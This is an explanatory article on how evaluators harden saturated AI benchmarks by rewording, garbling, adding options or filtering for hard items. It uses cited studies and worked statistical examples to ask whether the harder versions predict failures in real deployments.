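# Making saturated AI benchmarks harder, and whether the harder versions predict real-world failures

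## Saturated benchmarks and the ways of making them harder

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, with an agreed way of marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to show progress, and buyers and regulators use them to choose between systems or to decide which ones need closer watching. Most benchmarks stay the same while systems improve. Once the best systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and nobody can tell from the results which system is better.

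Evaluators often respond to saturation by hardening the benchmark, which means changing it so that scores fall and spread out again. They reword the questions, garble the text, or keep only the cases that current models get wrong. The new scores rank the systems more clearly, but the lowest-ranked systems do not necessarily fail more often in real use.

### Scores, rankings and sampling error

Benchmarking in its present form goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to check whether the AI research it funded was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this history and lists four parts of a benchmark: a statement of what the system has to predict, a dataset partly held back for testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard. A system's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items it gets right,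 and the leaderboard ranks systems by score. The ceiling is the highest score a system can realistically reach, which may be slightly below 100% if the answer key contains errors. On MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers consider the test solved.

A benchmark's ranking of models matters more than their scores, so a benchmark that no longer yields a ranking has lost its most transferable result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. Researchers built an image dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs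 ranked in the same order.

Any score also carries sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to imagine that the questions on a test are a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. A different draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble, and for a score s on n right-or-wrong questions it is

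√( s(1 − s) / n ).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that if a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the time, the model's true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, or about 8 points either way in this case.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, that is about 5.5 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could be luck. Comparing the models question by question, which requires their answers to every question, is more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and that shared difficulty cancels out. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results would reduce the standard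 error from 5.5 points to 3.9. Public leaderboards mostly list overall scores, so outsiders usually have to use the less precise comparison.

### A definition of saturation, and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as far as anyone can infer it from the results. People have also used the term more loosely, sometimes for any test on which models match humans. The stricter definition does not depend on human performance, so a benchmark still works if all the models beat the average person but differ measurably from one another.

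A benchmark has stagnated when the top systems' scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum. This may be because all current models share a weakness or because the marking is noisy. A better kind of model can end the stagnation. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example in their conference slides.

Their saturation index measures how tightly the top scores cluster. The calculation uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and has four steps.

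1. Replace the number of test items n by an effective size, n^0.5, the square root of n.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap: √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^0.5 + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^0.5 ).
3. Divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by that standard error. Call the result R.
4. Set S = exp(−R²).

S runs from 0 to 1. When the gap is much smaller than the error, R is near 0 and S is near 1, which means the benchmark is heavily saturated. As the gap grows, S falls quickly towards 0.

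The square root in the first step is a judgement call. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would make the standard errors of the largest ones so small that almost any gap would count as real. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to reduce this effect. The choice has large consequences, as the following invented case shows.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and therefore an effective size of 100. The best system scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%. An evaluator then makes the test harder, and the best and fifth-best scores fall to 70% and 55%.

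| | Original test | Hardened test |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 97% | 70% |
| Fifth-best score | 95% | 55% |
| Gap | 2 points | 15 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.8 points | 6.8 points |
| R | 0.72 | 2.22 |
| S | 0.59 | 0.007 |

The standard error more than doubles, because scores in the middle of the range are noisier than scores near the top. The gap grows by a much larger factor, and S drops from 0.59 to about 0.007. By this measure, the hardening has worked very well.

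With all 10,000 items in the textbook formula, the standard error on the original test would have been under 0.3 points, and the 2-point gap would have been seven times as large. An evaluator would have concluded that the test already separated the first and fifth systems and did not need to be made harder. Before making a large benchmark harder, it is therefore worth checking whether it can no longer rank the systems or whether their scores only look close together.

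The values of S in the table are calculated from two scores and a count of items, none of which measures failures outside the test. S also doesn't depend on which system got which score. If the system that led at 97% had dropped to fifth place at 55%, S would still be 0.007. The index can't help determine whether such a drop was due to a fragile system or an unlucky match between the system and the method of hardening.

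### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues computed S for 60 text benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports issued by large developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. Twenty-nine of the 60 had an S of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of 0.9 or more.

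MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is clearly saturated. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92. LiveBench has an even higher S, 0.99, but it is stagnant under the definition above, since its top models scored only about 79%, even though its makers refresh the questions regularly. The index depends only on how closely the scores cluster and doesn't account for their distance from the ceiling, so the 29 "saturated" benchmarks include some that are stagnant.

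The figure of 29 also depends on one setting in the calculation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. Using the full n shrinks every standard error, so the benchmarks that changed band must have moved towards less saturation. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). It seems fair to trust the study on which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but to treat "nearly half" as the result of one reasonable setting.

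The bands also don't line up with the usual 95% test. A gap passes that test when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an S below about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, had an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22 at the time of the study. It counts as having low saturation, even though its first and fifth models were not reliably distinguishable by the same formula.

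The study also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Public and private benchmarks were saturated to a similar degree, even though models cannot memorise test questions they have never seen. The Akhtar and Reuel slides list private test sets under "what does not prevent saturation". The sample included only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. That is enough to cast doubt on whether keeping questions private prevents saturation, but the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, in a more even comparison of 31 benchmarks with 28.

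Age and test-set size were most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The difference is not statistically significant, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who discuss the study in their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, call it only suggestive. Larger test sets were less saturated, but the formula for S includes the test-set size n, so some of that link comes from how S is calculated.

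A saturated benchmark can still be a good one. If the test measures a task well and every leading system scores near the ceiling, the most likely reason may be that they have all mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point themselves. Making such a test harder will still produce a spread of scores, which raises the question of what the differences between scores measure.

### New tests and harder versions of old ones

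The usual response to saturation is to write a new benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) mentions SuperGLUE, which followed the language-understanding suite GLUE, and MMLU-Pro, which followed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. Developers also stop reporting scores on the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but notes that developers may also omit scores because of cost or marketing.

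New benchmarks are slow and expensive to make. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from a group that includes the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that it is hard to write tests fast enough to keep up with the models. This matters especially for safety work, because developers use benchmark scores to decide which systems need stronger safeguards.

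Hardening starts from existing items that already have an answer key, so it takes less work than building a new benchmark. It also gives two scores for the same system on related material, a clean score on the original benchmark and a hardened score on the changed one. Because the evaluator knows what changed, the difference between these scores is easier to interpret than a drop from one benchmark to its successor, where the questions, subject matter and answer key may all have changed at once. Evaluators harden tests in three main ways.

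**Perturbing the inputs.** A perturbation changes the wording or setting of an item in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) took standard computing problems and had a language model rewrite each one, for up to ten rounds, until a panel of four other models failed to solve it. Automatic checks were meant to keep the answer the same. Accuracy fell by 29.6 points on problems that have a known fast algorithm and by 19.5 points on a class of problems with no known fast algorithm. The method's weakness is that a rewrite can change the problem itself. Three annotators reviewed 480 of the rewrites and judged that 20 had altered the task or introduced an error, and the team removed those.

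**Adding noise or load.** These methods keep the question the same but make the system do extra work to reach it. Bradley (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, replaced characters at random in the passages of a reading test. The models were hard to tell apart on clean text but had largely separated when 30% of the characters were replaced. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, added load instead, by joining two multiple-choice questions into one and by padding the answer options, for example with names of cities in a biology quiz. Noise is also a perturbation in the broad sense, but it differs in practice because an evaluator can adjust the amount. The evaluator can add noise until scores spread, but too much makes the answer impossible to recover.

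**Filtering for hard cases.** In adversarial filtering, the evaluator runs a chosen model, the filtering model, over the benchmark and discards the items it gets right. The pure form leaves the wording of every question unchanged. Looser versions select items with low scores across several models or add human checks. HealthBench Hard, which *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes, consists of 1,000 medical examples that frontier models found especially difficult. For *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over legal and other rules, the developers filtered automatically and then had people validate the remaining items. A filtered set is sure to be hard for the filtering model but may be barely harder for others. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot errors in medical reasoning, the developers cut 6,500 samples to 700, partly by keeping questions that GPT-4o-mini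 had failed all eight times it tried. Nine other models scored an average of 1.5 points lower on the smaller set, and the score of one of them did not fall.

Evaluators also combine these methods. Bradley filtered his questions before garbling them, and Sayeedi and colleagues used the panel's failures to guide their rewording. Hardening a benchmark can also overlap with writing a new one. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered questions while building the test, trying every question on leading models and rejecting the ones that a model answered correctly.

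People who publish a hardened benchmark claim that it separates systems, meaning that the gaps between their scores are larger than the measurement error. Scores and item counts are enough to check this, and MedPRMBench shows that a lower average score does not guarantee it. Publishers often also imply that the systems that do worst on the hardened test fail more often in real use. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a benchmark score alone supports conclusions only about the kind of data the test items came from, and hardening moves the items away from that data. The claim about real use therefore needs evidence of predictive validity, which means measuring the failures separately and comparing them with the scores.

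## What it takes for a harder test to predict failures

Whether a hardened benchmark has predictive validity depends on what its users want to predict. Suppose a bank is choosing a language model to answer customers' questions and has every candidate's score on a hardened benchmark. The bank could use those scores to make at least four kinds of forecast, and would need different data to check each one.

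### Four possible forecasts

The bank might want to know which system fails more often. To check whether the harder test predicts this, someone has to count the failures of several systems in use, rank the systems by those counts, and compare the ranking with the one from the test. The counts only need to be accurate enough to rank the systems, but the systems must receive similar requests. If staff send the difficult questions to the system they trust most, that system may end up with the worst record.

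Once a system is running, the bank might want to know whether a new version fails more or less often than the last. Checking whether a test can predict this requires failure rates from before and after a series of updates. Customers' questions change over time, so it is best to run both versions on the same requests or send each a random half of the traffic. A test that ranks very different systems well may still do badly on updates, because two versions of one system are usually much more alike than a large model and a small one.

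Checking whether a system's absolute failure rate is below some limit, such as one wrong answer in a thousand, requires a random sample of cases from actual use, and someone has to find every failure in that sample. The sample must be large if failures are rare. A system that gets through 1,000 random cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

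Finally, the bank might only want to know which kinds of failure exist. One confirmed example proves that a kind exists, provided the input could occur in real use. Hardened tests suit this purpose because they usually find failures faster than random sampling. Finding no failures of some kind is much weaker evidence that the kind doesn't exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, warns that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. An evaluator could check how well a test identifies kinds of failure by comparing the kinds it found with those users later ran into.

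Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* draws a related distinction between benchmarks used as a compass, which only have to point towards better systems, and benchmarks used as a certificate, which have to justify trusting a particular system. A compass is enough for ranking systems and comparing versions, but estimating the absolute failure rate requires a certificate. Koyejo adds that misreading a compass harms the developer, who wastes a training run, while wrongly certifying a system harms the users it later fails.

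Data on real-world failures are scarce. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and concluded that developers rarely validate benchmarks against deployment results. Researchers often have to use a stand-in, usually the score on another test.

### Measuring the match, and the gain over the clean score

The usual measure of predictive validity for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the systems by hardened score, ranks them again by failure rate in use, and takes the difference d between each system's two ranks. With n systems and no ties, the correlation is

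ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 if two lists rank the systems in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Some researchers prefer Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.5 means that the lists agree on three pairs out of four.

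A correlation estimated from only a few systems is very imprecise. For example, an evaluator might find a correlation of 0.6 between hardened scores and failure rates across ten systems. The standard way to get a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.693 here, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.378. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the hardened test could predict failures very well or not at all.

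| Number of systems | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 23 | 0.25 to 0.81 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Even these intervals are too narrow. Intervals for rank correlations should be slightly wider, and the formula treats the systems as independent, although models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods.

A high correlation between the hardened score and failures is also not enough if the clean score predicts those failures just as well. Psychologists call the improvement in prediction from adding a new measure incremental validity. To measure it, an evaluator first predicts failure rates from the clean score and facts such as the models' size and release date, then adds the hardened score and checks whether predictions improve for systems left out of the fitting.

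It is hard to show that a harder test predicts a particular kind of failure, because a model's general ability affects both its score and its failure rate. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models were better at nearly everything. Almost any test on which newer models do better will therefore correlate with almost any kind of failure that they make less often, even if the two have nothing else in common.

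Zhu then predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from scores on the other eleven. With linear methods, which fitted best, three underlying factors predicted better than one general factor, but they reduced the squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. With tree-based methods, the single factor predicted better.

Some harder tests can't add much to a ranking because they order models in nearly the same way as the original benchmark. GSM-plus-mini consists of altered versions of school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the two already rank models consistently. A harder test has more room to improve the ranking among the top models on a saturated benchmark, because their scores on the original problems barely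 differ. But an improvement is also hardest to demonstrate there when the set of systems is small.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, directly tested whether changing a benchmark improves its predictions. They ran 23 open models on four well-known tests of commonsense reasoning, a reworked version of each (two filtered and two paraphrased), and eight other tasks, such as following a character's mistaken belief or spotting an implausible sequence of physical events. The reworked versions were meant to repair flawed questions, not to lower scores, so they are only a rough guide to hardening.

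Three of the four reworked tests ranked the models much as the originals had and did not reliably improve the predictions. The fourth, WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of the pronoun test WinoGrande, ranked them differently and predicted worse. WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.88 with results on the mistaken-belief task, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation between a commonsense test and another task remained statistically significant.

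With 23 models and that many controls, the study could have missed a real effect. Some of the eight tasks were also very small, one with only 31 items, so their outcomes were noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. In a separate check, commonsense scores did improve predictions for model families left out of the fitting, most consistently on two of the tasks. This is some evidence for predictive validity, but the reworked tests had no consistent advantage over the originals.

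### Construct-irrelevant difficulty

A harder test can also separate systems for the wrong reason. Samuel Messick, a psychologist whose 1989 chapter on validity is a standard reference in educational testing, used the word "construct" for the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant difficulty comes from anything other than that ability. For example, if a mathematics exam uses long, convoluted sentences, a pupil who is good at mathematics but reads poorly will lose marks.

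Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on how people will use the system. Garbling the text of a reading test makes it partly a test of the ability to read garbled text. That ability matters for a system that reads messages bank customers type in a hurry on their phones, although few customers will mistype a third of the letters. It matters much less for a system that only reads printed contracts.

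*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports faulty items in bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles. The instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items required a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these items wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. An evaluator who selected hard questions by failure rate would have picked these first.

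In the main part of their study, published in September 2026, Desai and colleagues checked 56 benchmarks with 53 models, using two ideas from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept have convergent validity if they agree with one another, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different concepts. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four others, including bAbI, on which answer format distorted the rankings, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

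Tests of ability correlated with one another but did not measure clearly different things. A reasoning test typically correlated with a knowledge test about as strongly as with another reasoning test. Among safety tests, correlations were frequently near zero or negative, even between two tests of bias or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several aspects that don't correlate.

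Format mattered more than concept in predicting how closely two benchmarks would agree. In a subset of their collection, the researchers found that a shared format (multiple choice, exact text match or marking by a language model) had twice the weight of a shared concept, 0.275 against 0.138. When they grouped formats only into tests marked by a language model and all others, they found no positive effect of a shared concept. Making a multiple-choice test harder by asking for written answers could therefore change how models rank just because the format is different.

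Their best-known example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Making such items harder to reason about would lower scores without revealing any more bias.

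The study compared benchmarks with one another and collected no data on failures in use, so passing both checks doesn't show that a benchmark predicts those failures. A mislabelled benchmark could still predict them quite well if they come from poor reasoning.

### From hard cases to a failure rate

Even if every hard item is fair and realistic, a system's failure rate on hard items is not its failure rate in use. The failure rate in use is

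r = Σ (share of use × failure rate),

with one term for each type of case. Hardening changes the shares. A test made up entirely of hard cases gives them a share of 100%, whatever their share of real requests.

An invented example shows how this can rank two systems in the wrong order. Hard cases make up 1% of requests. System A fails on 20% of the hard cases and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, and system B fails on 10% and 0.2%. The table gives the expected failures in 10,000 requests, rounded to whole numbers.

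| | Requests | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Ordinary cases | 9,900 | 1 | 20 |
| All use | 10,000 | 21 (0.21%) | 30 (0.30%) |

B fails half as many times as A on the hard test. But A fails less often in use, because B is slightly worse on ordinary requests, which are 99 times as common as hard cases.

Getting the wrong answer also takes far fewer test items. By the standard-error formula for a gap between two scores, B's ten-point lead on hard items would reach the usual 95% threshold with about 100 items per system. A's lead of 0.09 points on random requests from actual use would need about 25,000 per system. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore get a statistically significant result in favour of the system that fails more in actual use.

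B could still be the better choice if failures on hard cases do more harm. Suppose an ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm and a hard-case failure does w. Over 10,000 requests, A causes about 20w + 1 units of harm and B about 10w + 20, so B does less harm once w exceeds about 1.9. If the ordinary failures are wrong opening hours and the hard ones are misread reports of fraud, w is surely far above 1.9. Even with all failures counted equally, B would do better if hard cases made up more than about 1.9% of requests. Two banks could therefore rightly choose different systems based on the same hardened scores if their hard cases differ in harm or frequency.

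An evaluator who knows how a harder test set differs from the original can sometimes use results on the harder set to estimate accuracy on the original. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, sorted images by how often earlier models had got them wrong. They built test sets with a larger share of hard images, measured accuracy at each level of difficulty, and then weighted the levels by their shares in the original data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, one network scored 69.1% on the harder mix. Reweighting gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original mix, where the network actually scored 76.7%.

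Reweighting only works if the hard items are a representative sample of all items at their level of difficulty. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues broke this condition when they also balanced the number of images per class, and their estimate for one network on pictures of clothing was 78.8% against a true 75.0%. Choosing items because a particular model fails on them is likely to break it too. If an evaluator has reworded or garbled every item, the test contains no original cases to reweight. The method also only estimates the score on the original benchmark. To estimate the failure rate in use, the evaluator still needs to know what share of real requests falls at each level of difficulty.

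### When rankings survive a change of test

The example of A and B depends on each system being better at a different type of case, which may be uncommon. Model rankings stayed much the same when ImageNot replaced ImageNet. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives other examples in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models that did well on CIFAR-10 also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carried over to many other datasets. Koyejo recounts that when researchers collected a new ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models barely changed. If hardening works the same way, a hardened test could give scores that are far too low and still identify the best system.

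*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simple explanation of how this can happen. Suppose a test set mixes easy and hard images, and classifiers that do better on the easy ones also do better on the hard ones. A new test set with more hard images will then lower every score without changing the classifiers' order. In the formula for r, changing the shares cannot reverse the order of two systems if one fails less often on every type of case.

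Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derived conditions under which models' scores on two datasets must fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. One condition is that the stronger of any two models gets right nearly everything the weaker one does. This held quite well among 66 ImageNet models. For every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and for about three-quarters of pairs the figure was less than 5%.

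The other condition limits how far the new data may differ from the old. For any three models, the share of items with each mixed pattern of successes and failures, such as the first two right and the third wrong, must not change too much. Between the original and new ImageNet test sets, these shares fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than a percentage point. Mania and Sra also show that a shift of this size can change the models' ranking if their errors are unrelated. In their example, models scoring 60%, 70% and 80% on the old data score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on the new.

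Selecting hard cases breaks these conditions. If an evaluator keeps only the items that a chosen model fails, the frequency of every pattern in which that model succeeds falls to zero. That is a 100% drop, compared with the 31% that the ImageNet shift allowed. The chosen model scores zero on the remaining items, so any weaker model that gets a few right overtakes it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) proves a similar straight-line result for a simplified classification problem, but the proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. Items selected because a model fails them don't meet that requirement, and neither do questions reworded until a panel of models gets them wrong. Random noise fits this requirement better because evaluators add it without looking at a model's answers, but heavy noise may still change the data too much.

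The objection means that rankings are not guaranteed to stay the same, but they still may, because Mania and Sra's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Someone therefore has to check each hardened benchmark against data on failures.

Language models often rank differently on different benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagree on the order of roughly one pair of models in four. The researchers suspected that some models had seen more material resembling a given test during training than others had. When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the average τ rose to 0.76, and disagreements fell to about one pair in eight.

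Zhang and colleagues recommend the extra training for choosing a model that the buyer plans to adapt. A bank that deploys a model without adapting it has to rely on the unadjusted rankings, which disagree on the order of about a quarter of model pairs even before the benchmarks are made harder.

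## Noise, extra load and rewording in text benchmarks

The meaning of a lower score on a hardened text benchmark depends on whether the evaluator added work or changed only surface details of the questions. A model that does badly on damaged text may just be bad at repairing text, but one that fails when a name is changed from Anna to Maria was probably not solving the original question reliably.

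### Garbled passages

Bradley's garbling method uses questions that each come with a passage to read. Each character in the passage has probability p of being replaced by one picked at random from 256 possibilities, while the question and answer options stay clean. The evaluator runs the test at several values of p and plots the score as a curve, s(p), where s(0) is the score on the clean passage and s(1) is the score when the passage is pure noise.

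Even a modest noise rate damages many words. If each letter is altered with probability p, a five-letter word survives intact with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is about 17% at p = 0.3 and 1% at p = 0.6. At 0.3, a model has to reconstruct most words from the remaining letters, and at 0.6 it has few letters left to work from.

Bradley took 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose answers appear in the passage, and had GPT-4o write two wrong options for each. Models could answer many of these without the passage: in early trials, the best model scored about 65% with the passage completely garbled, compared with 33% for blind guessing. Bradley first tried asking models whether they had enough information to answer, but those that answered no still picked the right option more often than chance. He then gave the questions without their passages to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and kept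 the 1,027 that both got wrong.

Twelve models took the garbled test. At garbling rates of 0.3 and above, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly ahead. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two other reasoning models did much worse. One of them, o3-mini, ranked below Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, at a rate of 0.4. Phi-3-medium, a small model, matched much larger ones on clean text but dropped to the level of the other small models once the text was garbled.

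These differences are partly noise. A score near 50% on 1,027 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two models must differ by roughly 4.3 points to pass the usual 95% test. Bradley's plots show bands of one standard error on each side, so two bands can be separate when the gap is just over 3 points.

The ranking also depends on the rate. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro did comparatively well up to a rate of 0.5, then dropped below the other models at 0.6. Bradley attributes this to how he chose the questions. He kept only those that GPT-4o and Gemini got wrong when guessing without the passage, and a model has to fall back on such guesses when the passage is nearly unreadable.

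He recommends rates between 0.3 and 0.4, because scores spread most there. Forecasting failures in use would instead require a rate that matches the damage in real messages, which is probably far lower. Real damage also follows patterns that random characters don't reproduce. Scanners confuse letters that look alike, and people typing hit neighbouring keys.

### Extra options and paired questions

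Ivanov and Volkov made questions harder to answer without changing their text. For example, a question might ask which planet is closest to the Sun and offer the options 0 Venus, 1 Mars, 2 Mercury and 3 Earth. The evaluator can mix in Lima, Oslo, Nairobi, Hanoi, Perth and Quito, so that the model chooses from ten options. The evaluator can also pair the question with another, such as how many sides a hexagon has (0 five, 1 six, 2 seven, 3 eight). The model must then give both answers as one number, here 21 (2 for Mercury, 1 for six).

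Adding obviously wrong answer options, such as Oslo in a question about planets, lowered every model's score in an experiment by Ivanov and Volkov. They used WMDP-bio, the biology part of a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Going from four options to ten cut scores by 9 to 13% in relative terms, and going to 26 cut them by 11 to 17%.

Fewer lucky guesses can explain only part of that. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options it scores 80% plus a quarter of the remaining 20%, or 85%. With ten equally plausible options it would score 82%, a relative drop of about 3.5%. A model that ruled out the cities would still score 85%. The measured drops were around three times as large, so the longer list must have reduced the models' accuracy in some other way.

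All the models showed a similar pattern, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to tell them apart. If every score falls by the same proportion, the gaps between scores shrink too, while the standard errors grow because the scores move towards the middle of the range. In this invented example, two models take a 1,000-question test and each loses 11% of its score.

| | Four options | Ten options |
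|---|---|---|
| Better model | 88.0% | 78.3% |
| Weaker model | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Gap | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The harder test leaves more room for future models to improve, but it is worse at telling these two apart.

The effects of pairing varied much more. On WMDP-bio, smaller models lost more than larger ones. On MMLU-Pro, which already has ten options per question, GPT-4o mini got only a third as many right as when the questions came singly. Scoring can account for part of such drops. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, a model that gets 90% of single questions right should get about 81% of pairs right even if pairing doesn't confuse it. In one comparison, Ivanov and Volkov marked each question separately to avoid this, and performance still fell a lot.

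They suspected that scores dropped because the format was new to the models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on pairs of questions from the chemistry part of WMDP, then retested them on the other benchmarks. Both models improved but still did significantly worse on pairs than on single questions. Showing a model four solved pairs before the test made no significant difference. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains some of the drop, and a developer could remove that part with a little training, without making the model any better at biology.

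Ivanov and Volkov combined both methods in Re-MMLU, a version of MMLU with paired questions and ten options each, and tested models on a small subset of it. The smaller models scored below 10%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The larger models scored within about five points, on average, of their results on MMLU-Pro, which took subject experts far more work to build. Ivanov and Volkov wonder whether decoding paired questions could substitute for the reasoning that MMLU-Pro requires. Similar scores are weak evidence for that, because two tests can both lower a model's score by 20 points for unrelated reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the models that gained most from extra reasoning on MMLU-Pro also gained most on Re-MMLU.

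### Typos, spacing and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, the largest recent study of surface changes, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) rewrote eight well-known benchmarks. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, along with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some rewrites added typos or split and merged words. Others added stray characters at both ends of the question, or material such as an emotional phrase or a persona for the model to adopt. In others, GPT-4o paraphrased the question.

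The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change of its kind, so typical changes lowered accuracy less.

| | Word-level changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
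| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt large and small models by similar amounts. Padding and added material hurt the smallest Llama model far more than the commercial ones, so they separate models better. Paraphrases barely affected most models. Romanou and colleagues point out that this may be because GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, uses a standard style that other models handle easily, in which case human paraphrases might do more damage.

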